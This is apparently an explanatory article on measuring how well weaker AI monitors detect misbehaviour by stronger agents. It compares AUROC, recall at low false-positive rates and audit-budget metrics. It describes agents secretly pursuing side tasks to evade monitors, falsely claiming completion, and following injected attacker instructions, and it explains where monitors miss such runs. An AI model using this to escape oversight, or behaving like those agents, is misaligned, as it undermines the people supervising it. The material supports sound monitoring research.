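# How the choice of metric shapes measured monitor performance as the capability gap grows

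## What is measured when a weaker model monitors a stronger one?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands on a computer, edit files and look things up on the web. Companies run more agents than their staff could watch, so they have a second model, the monitor, read the record of what each agent, the monitored model, did. The monitor then gives the record a suspicion score, with a higher score meaning that misbehaviour is more likely.

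The monitor is often less capable than the agent, partly to save money, since a monitor has to read everything the agent produces. A developer may also find an older or smaller model easier to trust, because the most capable model is usually the one whose behaviour is in doubt. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) assume that the monitor is reliable and that the agent may be secretly pursuing some other goal, and they choose six cheap monitors that are all markedly weaker than the agent. If a developer keeps the same monitor as agents improve, the capability gap widens. How fast detection gets worse as this happens depends partly on the models and partly on the metric researchers choose to report.

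### From a transcript to a flag

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a prototype evaluation in January 2026. An agent receives a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election on Wikipedia. In some runs it also receives a side task to complete without alerting the monitor, such as copying a line of text into a particular file or installing a software package with a known severe vulnerability. Runs with a side task stand in for misbehaviour, and the rest count as honest. The experimenters can calculate an error rate only because they assigned the tasks and so know which runs are which.

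After the run, the monitor receives the transcript, the main task and an instruction to look for work on anything else. It does not see the side task. It returns a number between 0 and 1.

Detection rates can differ considerably depending on what the transcript contains, even when the monitor, the agent and therefore the capability gap stay the same. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and an experimenter can show that reasoning to the monitor or withhold it. In figures that METR corrected in July 2026, monitors caught GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting in 52% of runs on average with the reasoning hidden, and in 80% with it visible. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. The effect may have been smaller because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, though monitors were already catching it often without them.

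A monitor flags a run when the run's suspicion score exceeds a threshold. METR sets this threshold separately for each pairing of monitor and agent, at the score that only 5% of honest runs exceed. For one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so a run that GPT-5 rated 80% likely to be innocent would still have been flagged. Suspicion scores are safer to read as a ranking than as probabilities, because a flag depends on how a run scores relative to honest runs.

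In the formal set-up of Ben-Levi and colleagues, flagged runs go to a human supervisor with limited time. They define a good monitor as one that catches as many misbehaving runs as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of honest ones. Larger operations add more steps between the flag and the human. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company ran a two-stage sweep that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. That is about 1.9% of the total, but still far more than any team of people could read. Anthropic used its own models, along with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, to establish what had happened.

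### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor scores fifteen runs on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten are honest and five are misbehaving.

- Honest runs: 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 70
- Misbehaving runs: 15, 35, 60, 80, 95

With the threshold at 50, the monitor flags three of the five misbehaving runs, so its recall, the share of misbehaving runs it flags, is 60%. Many papers call this the true-positive rate. The monitor also flags one honest run, which scored 70, so its false-positive rate, the share of honest runs it flags, is 10%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

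| Threshold | Honest runs flagged | False-positive rate | Misbehaving runs flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 25 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve for a monitor that guessed at random would follow the diagonal between those corners, while the curve for a perfect monitor would run up the left edge and then along the top.

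AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain this equivalence in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, written for radiologists, who were rating scans for signs of disease. They calculate AUROC by comparing every positive case with every negative one and averaging the results, where each pair counts as 1 if the positive case ranks higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

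Pairing each of the five misbehaving runs with each of the ten honest runs makes 5 × 10 = 50 pairs. The misbehaving runs with scores of 95 and 80 each beat all ten honest runs. The run with 60 beats nine, and the run with 35 beats eight. The run with 15 beats five and ties with one, which gives it 5.5 because a tie counts as half. The total is 10 + 10 + 9 + 8 + 5.5 = 42.5, so the AUROC is 42.5 ÷ 50 = 0.85. Measuring the area under the plotted curve gives the same value.

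Hanley and McNeil do the same with real data, in which one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases form 2,958 pairs, and the count came to 2,642, or 0.893 of the total. Five grades produce many ties, and a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave a slightly larger area, 0.911. The pair-counting interpretation needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It also ignores the size of the difference between scores, so AUROC would still be 0.85 if the top misbehaving run in the example had scored 71 instead of 95.

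Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC do not depend on prevalence, the share of runs that contain misbehaviour. Recall is calculated only from misbehaving runs and the false-positive rate only from honest ones, so changing the mix does not change either rate, or the AUROC calculated from them. Experimenters choose the prevalence in a test. It is a third in the toy example and about 63% in the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues, which uses 1,037 misbehaving runs and 620 honest ones. No company would expect a prevalence that high among its own agents.

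A respectable AUROC can still leave reviewers with a lot of work. If the toy monitor, with its threshold at 50, checks 10,000 runs of which 10 are misbehaving, it flags 6 of those 10 at 60% recall. At a 10% false-positive rate, it also flags 999 of the 9,990 honest runs. Reviewers would then have about 168 flagged runs to check for every real case among them. This is why researchers who have deployment in mind tend to fix the false-positive rate at a low value before measuring recall. METR chose 5% as a compromise, since a much lower rate would have required many more honest runs to locate the threshold with any confidence.

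### The capability gap

The capability gap is how much more capable the monitored model is than the monitor. Researchers use several scales to measure it.

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game that either the monitor or the monitored model wins, and use the standard formula:

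$$P(\text{monitor wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{monitored}} - E_{\text{monitor}})/400}}$$

When the monitor and the model it monitors have equal ratings, the monitor wins half the time. It wins about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Those percentages hold only for ratings earned in the oversight game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They model skill at the game as a function of this general rating. Skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once extra ability no longer helps. The slope of the middle stretch differs from game to game and between the two roles, so a 400-point lead on Chatbot Arena can correspond to a large advantage over the monitor or to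 hardly any. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability, and the ratings may partly reflect which answers people like.

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. The capability gap is then the agent's horizon divided by the monitor's, so an agent with a four-hour horizon and a monitor with a one-hour horizon have a gap of 4. An advantage of this scale is that it refers to the kind of work agents do, although most of the tasks behind it are software tasks.

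Benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of test questions that each model gets right, are simpler, but they distinguish poorly between models near the top of the scale. Two models that score 97% and 99% may differ a good deal on problems harder than any in the test. Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, is exact when developers disclose it, but many do not. A recent small model can also outperform an older large one, so parameter count works best for comparing models within a single family.

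There is no fixed conversion between these scales, and the choice among them can change the shape of a curve. Suppose detection falls by ten percentage points each time the horizon ratio quadruples, from 1 to 4 to 16. The decline looks sharp at first and then levels off when plotted against the ratio, but it is a straight line when plotted against the ratio's logarithm. A description of a decline as steep or gentle therefore needs to specify the scale.

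Researchers can also widen the gap in two ways, by using weaker monitors or stronger agents. Ben-Levi and colleagues keep one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, and vary the monitor. The comparison is clean because every monitor reads the same runs, but it shows what happens when monitors get worse, and a developer planning ahead wants to know what happens when agents get better. Varying the agent tests that directly, but each agent produces different transcripts, including honest ones, so the threshold has to be adjusted for each agent. Engels and colleagues, like METR, vary both the monitor and the agent, which also makes it possible to check whether pairs with the same gap but different absolute ability behave alike.

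People extrapolate the curve of detection against the capability gap to models that nobody has built yet. Engels and colleagues, for example, use fitted trends to estimate how well oversight would work against stronger systems. A steeper decline in detection would suggest that today's monitors will need replacing sooner.

### Four numbers for one monitor

Such a curve needs something on its vertical axis, and there are four main candidates. The fifteen toy runs give a value for each.

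AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks runs, averaged over every threshold, including ones that no reviewer could live with. Here it is 0.85.

Recall at a low false-positive rate measures how much the monitor catches while false alarms stay tolerable. Recall here is 60% when the false-positive rate is limited to 10%, and 40% when no false alarms are allowed.

Audit-budget safety is the chance that misbehaviour is caught, or that none gets through, when reviewers have the resources to inspect only a certain share of runs, called the audit budget. With time to inspect three of the fifteen runs, a reviewer would open those with scores of 95, 80 and 70 and find two of the five misbehaving ones. Whether that counts as partial success or failure depends on how much harm a single missed run can do.

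Usefulness is the share of honest work that keeps its value after flagging, review and blocking. If the operator discards every flagged run, a threshold of 50 preserves nine in ten honest runs. Catching all five misbehaving runs requires a threshold of 10, at which the operator also discards half of the honest work.

All four come from the same fifteen scores, yet a change that improves one can damage another. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives an example, using monitors that read an agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) instead of its transcript. In one exploratory trial, the researchers optimised a monitor for only the part of the ROC curve below a 10% false-positive rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and it raised false alarms on 6.7% of honest cases, down from 8.7%. The training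 method is unproven, because the researchers had already looked at the test results and a version built for a 5% limit did badly, with recall dropping from 71.9% to 57.4%. But an operator who could tolerate false alarms on 10% of honest cases would have picked the original monitor over the 10% version if they chose by AUROC, even though the original caught less.

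## Why can AUROC barely move while recall at a low false-positive rate collapses?

Unlike the retrained monitor in that trial, a monitor that simply gets worse loses both AUROC and recall, but can lose them at very different speeds. AUROC can stay above 0.9 while recall at a 1% false-positive rate drops from 95% to 37%, even when the scores for each class follow an ordinary bell curve.

### Two bell curves

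Suppose the suspicion scores of honest runs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of misbehaving runs follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of d. The separation, d, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. When d = 0, the two curves coincide and the monitor does no better than guessing.

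To find AUROC, the chance that a random misbehaving run outscores a random honest one, subtract the honest score from the misbehaving one. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, here with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The misbehaving run ranks higher whenever the difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the same formula for scores that combine many measurements into one. Their paper is about language models that check answers to maths problems, so wrong answers take the place of misbehaving runs.

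For recall, the operator first picks a false-positive rate α and puts the threshold at z, the score that only a share α of honest runs exceed. For rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, z is 1.64, 2.33 and 3.09. A misbehaving run exceeds z with probability

$$\text{recall} = \Phi(d - z)$$

We now assume that d falls by equal steps as the capability gap grows. Real monitors may not behave this way, but under this assumption any nonlinearity in the results must come from the metrics. The figures below are illustrative and were calculated from the two formulas, not measured.

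| Separation d | AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

As d falls from 4 to 2, AUROC drops by 0.076 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate drops by 58 percentage points. AUROC's useful range runs only from 0.5 to 1, half as wide as recall's, but doubling its drop to adjust for this still gives only about 15 points.

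At the bottom of the table, AUROC falls more than recall. Between d = 1 and d = 0, AUROC loses 0.26, its largest drop, while recall loses only 8 points because it was already close to its floor. A small loss of separation lowers recall more than AUROC when the separation is above about 1.16, and lowers AUROC more when it is below that. At a separation of 1.16, AUROC is 0.79 and recall is 12%.

The timing of the collapse also depends on the false-positive rate. Recall drops fastest when d is close to z, because the peak of the misbehaving curve is then crossing the threshold. At d = 3, the monitor catches 91% of misbehaving runs at a 5% false-positive rate but fewer than half at 0.1%.

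AUROC compares misbehaving runs with all honest runs, most of which are easy to outscore. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate counts only the misbehaving runs that score above 99% of honest runs. At d = 2, the average misbehaving run outscores 97.7% of honest runs, so it ranks high but still falls short of the 99% needed to be flagged.

The part of the ROC plot to the left of a 1% false-positive rate is only 0.01 wide, so changes in recall there can change AUROC by at most 0.01. In an extreme case where every misbehaving run scored above 98% of honest runs and below the other 2%, the monitor would have an AUROC of 0.98 but would catch none of the misbehaving runs at a 1% false-positive rate.

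Suppose a researcher measures recall and AUROC only at d = 4 and d = 3, then extrapolates each to d = 0 with a straight line. The predicted recall is 14%, but the true value is 1%. The predicted AUROC is 0.94, which would suggest a good monitor, but the true value is 0.5.

### When some runs look exactly honest

In the bell-curve model, every misbehaving run looks a little less suspicious at each step. A monitor could also fail completely on some runs and not at all on others. Suppose a fraction m of misbehaving runs get scores that follow the same distribution as honest ones, while the rest score higher than any honest run. A run from the detectable group outscores every honest run, and a run from the undetectable group outscores half of them on average. This gives

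$$\text{AUROC} = (1-m) + \frac{m}{2} = 1 - \frac{m}{2}$$

$$\text{recall} = (1-m) + m\alpha \approx 1 - m$$

The small term mα appears because the threshold flags undetectable runs as often as honest ones. Both metrics now fall linearly as m grows. Recall falls about twice as fast as AUROC throughout, so it does not collapse. The next table, also an illustration, compares the two models at the same AUROC.

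| AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR, two bell curves | Recall at 1% FPR, undetectable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.983 | 75% | 97% |
| 0.921 | 37% | 84% |
| 0.760 | 9% | 53% |
| 0.500 | 1% | 1% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 can therefore miss 63 of every hundred misbehaving runs, or only 16. If scores follow bell curves and the curve for misbehaving runs is twice as wide as the one for honest runs, the same AUROC gives a recall of 66% at a 1% false-positive rate. If it is half as wide, recall is 7%. Without any assumption about the distributions, recall at that false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 93%.

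Researchers can tell the two models apart by reporting recall at more than one false-positive rate. At an AUROC of 0.92, the bell-curve monitor catches 64%, 37% and 14% of misbehaving runs at false-positive rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The other monitor catches 85%, 84% and 84%. An operator who cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of honest runs would lose almost none of the catches with the second monitor, but more than half of them with the first.

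### AUROC as an average over review budgets

AUROC also has an exact relationship to recall that holds for any distribution of scores. Let b be the audit budget, also called the review budget, and suppose reviewers always start with the highest scores. Let R(b) be the share of misbehaving runs they find, and let p be the prevalence. Gulati and Wunder prove that

$$\int_0^1 R(b)\,db = \frac{p}{2} + (1-p)\cdot\text{AUROC}$$

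The left-hand side is recall averaged over all budgets from 0 to 100%. At a fixed prevalence, AUROC is a linear function of this average.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) had already proved the identity without calculus in *Threshold Choice Methods*. Choosing a budget at random is equivalent to picking one run at random from all the runs and reviewing every run that scores above it. With probability p, the chosen run is misbehaving, and on average half of the misbehaving runs score above it. With probability 1 − p, it is honest, and the average share of misbehaving runs that score above it is the AUROC. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the formula.

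Gulati and Wunder use calculus, which deals with tied scores as well. If F is the false-positive rate, the reviewed share is made up of misbehaving and honest runs:

$$b = pR + (1-p)F$$

A small increase in the budget is therefore db = p dR + (1 − p) dF. Substituting this into the average gives

$$\int R\,db = p\int_0^1 R\,dR + (1-p)\int_0^1 R\,dF$$

The first integral on the right is ½, and the second is the area under the ROC curve.

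We can check the formula on the fifteen toy runs. As the number of runs reviewed rises from one to fifteen, recall goes 20%, 40%, 40%, 60%, 60%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 90% and then 100% six times. The 90% comes from averaging over the two runs tied at 15. These fifteen values average 76.7%. With a finite number of runs N, the formula has an extra term of 1/(2N), so it gives 1/6 + (2/3 × 0.85) + 1/30 = 0.767, which matches.

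In deployment, where misbehaviour should be rare, p/2 is tiny and average recall is almost equal to AUROC. An AUROC of 0.92 then means that reviewers would find about 92% of misbehaving runs on average if their budget were picked at random between 0 and 100% of transcripts. Half of those budgets would have them read more than half of all transcripts. Budgets no larger than the 1.9% of transcripts that Anthropic's sweep flagged get only about a fiftieth of the weight in the average.

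AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates, so a sharp fall in recall at low rates may barely change it. When misbehaviour is rare, the false-positive rate is nearly equal to the share of cases reviewed. In the bell-curve table, reducing the separation from 4 to 2 then lowers recall by 58 percentage points at a 1% review budget, 23 points at 10% and only 2 points at 50%.

The recall that corresponds to a given AUROC also depends on prevalence. At the 63% prevalence in the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to an average recall of only 66%, because a small budget cannot cover so many misbehaving runs, however well the monitor ranks them.

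Two changes to the ranking can also lower AUROC by the same amount but have very different effects on recall. In the toy example, swapping the misbehaving run that scored 80 with the honest run that scored 70 reverses one pair in fifty and lowers AUROC by 0.02. Swapping the misbehaving run at 35 with the honest run at 30 also lowers it by 0.02. If a reviewer has time for only two runs, the first swap lowers recall from 40% to 20%, and the second doesn't change it.

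*Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications* (2019) warns against choosing a classifier by AUROC when an organisation can act on only a few cases. In one of Gulati and Wunder's comparisons, where reviewers could check 5% of answers, a score with an AUROC of 0.858 found 40% of the wrong ones, while a score with an AUROC of 0.873 found 31%.

AUROC suits someone who has no idea how much review will be possible. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if the share of cases flagged is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the expected cost of errors falls linearly as AUROC rises. They use this result to defend AUROC against critics who argued that it has no sensible interpretation as a cost.

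Their own example shows how much that condition matters. They compare two models with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.67. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first has an expected loss of 0.510 and the second 0.375, so the model with the lower AUROC is better. If the user instead adjusts the flagged share to the relative severity of the two kinds of error, the losses are 0.188 and 0.248, and the first model is better. Companies that monitor agents usually have some idea of how many transcripts their staff can read, which weakens the case for averaging over every possibility.

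### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued at length about whether apparent sudden jumps in ability as language models grow come from the models or from the metric. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach some critical scale, after which they perform well above chance. Such jumps worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

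*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, and only a perfect answer earns credit, its expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls linearly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Digits are not really independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

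"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how the choice of metric affects measured improvement in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of perfect answers jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them showed smooth improvement. A success rate of one in a thousand usually looks like zero on a small test, and with more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right.

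Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Two of its 39 preferred metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option. The researchers also deliberately created jumps in image models that had been improving smoothly, by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

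The paper leaves open the possibility of real jumps, and it does not tell researchers to give up sharp metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the argument as one about prediction. On this reading, if an ability counts as emergent because nobody could predict it, and a smoother metric would have made it predictable, then the emergence was a mirage.

Some jumps in performance still appear after the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and plotted their results against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then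 rose.

Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, and the turning point remained. The first metric was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The second was the Brier score, a squared error, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the turning point, as the mirage argument would predict, but only because the models became less confident in their wrong answers. Until the loss reached 2.2, they did no better than a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%, which gets a Brier score of 0.75. A continuous metric can therefore mislead a researcher who does not compare it with guessing.

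In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides of the debate over whether capabilities emerge suddenly or gradually. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the data, and then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successful models and one of failures. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

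They found similar clusters when they partly reset a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. This takes less compute than training large models from scratch but gives less direct evidence about them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also agrees that continuous measures should be used, and still reports discontinuities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

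### What carries over to monitors

Recall at a low false-positive rate behaves much like the share of perfect sums. In the bell-curve model, recall at a 1% false-positive rate loses 38 points in a single step even though separation falls at a constant rate. A steep fall in recall is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the monitor or the monitored model.

It would be a mistake, though, to treat AUROC as the smooth metric that shows the true trend. AUROC bends as well, and it is flattest while the monitor is still good, which is when a warning would be most useful. The quantity that falls evenly in this model is d, and a researcher can recover it from either metric by reversing the formulas:

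$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) \qquad\qquad d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) + z$$

If d falls linearly as the capability gap grows, the metric caused the bend in the original curve. If the two formulas give different values of d, the scores do not follow two bell curves of equal width. For example, the undetectable-fraction monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 has an apparent separation of about 2.0 by the first formula and 3.3 by the second.

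The word "mirage" fits monitoring less well. Partial credit for four correct digits out of five makes sense when measuring how a model's arithmetic is developing, but a misbehaving run that scores just below a monitor's threshold goes unreviewed, as does one that scores far below it. Low recall is a real loss to the operator, and only its apparent suddenness depends on the choice of metric. A research team might reasonably use d to forecast when a monitor will stop being adequate, and recall at the operator's own false-positive rate to decide whether it is adequate now.

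Real turning points are also possible. The work of Du and colleagues suggests looking for them by checking whether the break appears at the same place under several metrics, including continuous ones. If a monitored model reached the rising stretch of the skill curve used by Engels and colleagues, d itself could start to fall. AUROC and recall would then both turn at the same capability gap, though AUROC might turn only slightly if the monitor started out strong.

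The findings of Zhao and colleagues are closer to the undetectable-fraction model, in which each run is either obvious or invisible to the monitor and only the proportions change. An average can then decline gradually even though the monitor either clearly catches a given run or misses it completely. A histogram of suspicion scores for the misbehaving runs would show this split as two humps, where the bell-curve model predicts one. Neither AUROC nor recall at a single threshold can reveal it.

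## Do real monitors look good on AUROC and poor at low false-positive rates?

Some monitors with a high AUROC perform poorly at low false-positive rates, but others with an equally high AUROC perform well. Among recent monitors with an AUROC above 0.93, the reported share of positive cases caught at false-positive rates of 3% or less ranges from 18% to 94%. By contrast, weak language models reading the transcripts of a much stronger agent often have a mediocre AUROC.

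### Six weak monitors and one strong agent

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested six monitors on the same runs by Claude Opus 4.6, taken from a benchmark whose developers made the misbehaviour hard to spot. The monitors received the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 31 of the 620 honest runs (5%).

Each monitor worked in three ways. In the simplest, it read all the agent's actions in one pass and scored the run. In a two-stage version, it first picked out the steps that most deserved attention and then scored the run from those steps alone. The third version added short hints to the two-stage version, mostly from conventional software, about which steps were connected, which affected security and which had effects that the user's task did not authorise.

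Hints raised AUROC by up to 0.21 for the two weakest monitors, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4.1-mini, and by up to 0.07 for more capable ones such as Qwen3.6-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Recall at a 5% false-positive rate rose by up to 19 percentage points for very weak monitors and up to 8 points for slightly stronger ones. With hints, Qwen3.6-Flash caught 51.8% of misbehaving runs at that rate, which Ben-Levi and colleagues single out as impressive, but it still missed almost half.

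For the weakest monitors, the hints look more effective by AUROC than by recall. AUROC rose by 0.21, which is 42% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, while recall rose by 19 points, only 19% of its range. Without hints, the ROC curves of these monitors levelled off early, so accepting more false alarms caught few extra misbehaving runs. Hints raised that part of the curve, which adds a lot to AUROC, but few reviewers could handle the false-positive rates there. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suggest using hinted monitors for early screening, before a stricter check, and not yet for the final decision. All six monitors had their highest AUROC with hints, but only five had their highest recall with them.

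The researchers also tested many variations of three of the monitors on a random subset of 200 honest and 200 misbehaving runs. Each cell in the table below gives AUROC and then recall at a 5% false-positive rate, and the weakest monitor is on the left. In the three "warning" rows, the hints included a note, worded more confidently in each row, on how the agent might be trying to mislead the monitor. In the last row, the researchers averaged five scores from the monitor for each run.

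| Version of the hints | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 / 18% | 0.81 / 51% | 0.81 / 43% |
| Neutral warning | 0.72 / 31% | 0.81 / 47% | 0.82 / 42% |
| Measured warning | 0.73 / 16% | 0.85 / 58% | 0.85 / 54% |
| Sceptical warning | 0.71 / 14% | 0.85 / 56% | 0.84 / 60% |
| Standard, five scores averaged | 0.70 / 22% | 0.86 / 60% | 0.84 / 49% |

With the standard hints, Qwen3.6-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini have the same AUROC, but Qwen3.6-Flash's recall is 8 points higher. Both score 0.13 higher on AUROC than GPT-4.1-mini. AUROC only runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1, so doubling that gain to compare it with recall makes it 26 points. Recall rises by 33 points for Qwen3.6-Flash and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the two metrics show broadly similar improvements over GPT-4.1-mini. AUROC flattens mainly above 0.9, and all three monitors score below that.

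Choosing the best version of a monitor is harder, because AUROC and recall can favour different ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the measured warning gives the highest AUROC, but the neutral one catches almost twice as many misbehaving runs. For GPT-5.4-mini, the measured warning again gives the highest AUROC, but the sceptical one gives the highest recall. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the threshold depends on the ten highest scores among the 200 honest runs.

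The metric also affects how much credit each part of a monitor gets. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested a monitor in which GPT-4.1-mini picked out the steps and GPT-5.4-mini did the scoring. They report that this pair closed 91% of the gap between using GPT-4.1-mini for both stages and using GPT-5.4-mini for both. That percentage fits the AUROCs, which were 0.68 for GPT-4.1-mini alone, 0.80 for the pair and 0.81 for GPT-5.4-mini alone. Recall was 18%, 35% and 43% respectively, so the pair closed only 68% of the gap in recall.

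Qwen3.6-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini do better at a low false-positive rate than their AUROC suggests. If the scores of honest and misbehaving runs followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 would give a recall of 34%. If some misbehaving runs were undetectable and the rest obvious, recall would be 64%. The measured recalls of 51% and 43% fall between these predictions, which suggests that some misbehaving runs stand out clearly while many look much like honest ones. GPT-4.1-mini's recall is close to its bell-curve prediction of 16%.

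*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests ways to detect agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. A small conventional classifier had an AUROC of 0.834. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of just over 5%. At that rate, a monitor with the same AUROC would find about 40% of the false claims if its scores for runs with and without them followed normal distributions of equal variance. The strongest language model given the same job found 13% of the false claims when it flagged 10% of runs.

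Near misses are one reason a monitor can have high AUROC but low recall. Claude Opus 5 annotated 1,200 misbehaving runs that the two-stage monitors had missed without hints, 200 from each monitor. In 272 of them, the monitor had identified the misbehaviour and not settled on an innocent explanation, but its score was below the threshold. If such a run outscored most honest runs, it counts almost fully towards AUROC but not at all towards recall.

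### Probes with a high AUROC

Monitors that read a model's internal activations often have AUROCs above 0.9, where a small difference in AUROC can hide a large difference in recall. They usually rely on a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests probes on several tasks, two of which have enough data for a useful comparison. One task is to identify high-stakes inputs, and the other is to predict, before a small Llama model starts to answer, whether it will refuse the request. The positive cases in these tasks are not misbehaviour, but the statistics work the same way.

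The study compares monitors that use text, activations or both. It uses cautious thresholds to keep the false-positive rate to at most 5%, so the actual rates are below that limit.

| Task | Information used | AUROC | Actual false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% |
| High-stakes inputs | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |
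| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% |
| Refusals | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% |

On high-stakes inputs, letting a monitor read activations as well as text raises its AUROC by less than 0.02 but its recall by 26 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). Someone who saw only the AUROCs might decide that reading activations isn't worthwhile. Part of the recall gain comes from the thresholds, because the text-only monitor's threshold was stricter.

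A monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 had 64% recall at an actual false-positive rate of 0.7%, where equal-width bell curves with the same AUROC would give only 48%. The nominal rate was 5%, at which the curves would give 78%, so the result looks poor to a reader who sees only the nominal rate. Recall for the refusal monitor that uses both sources was also higher than bell curves would give, at 72% rather than 57%. These monitors do miss many cases that their AUROC might lead a reader to expect them to catch, but they are not unusually weak at low false-positive rates. Readers can see this only if researchers report the actual false-positive rate as well as the target.

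One monitor in the study had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 positive cases. It was meant to predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in material the agent read. The agent attempted each case up to ten times. The AUROC compares individual attempts, while the detection figure counts whole cases. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any safe attempt in it.

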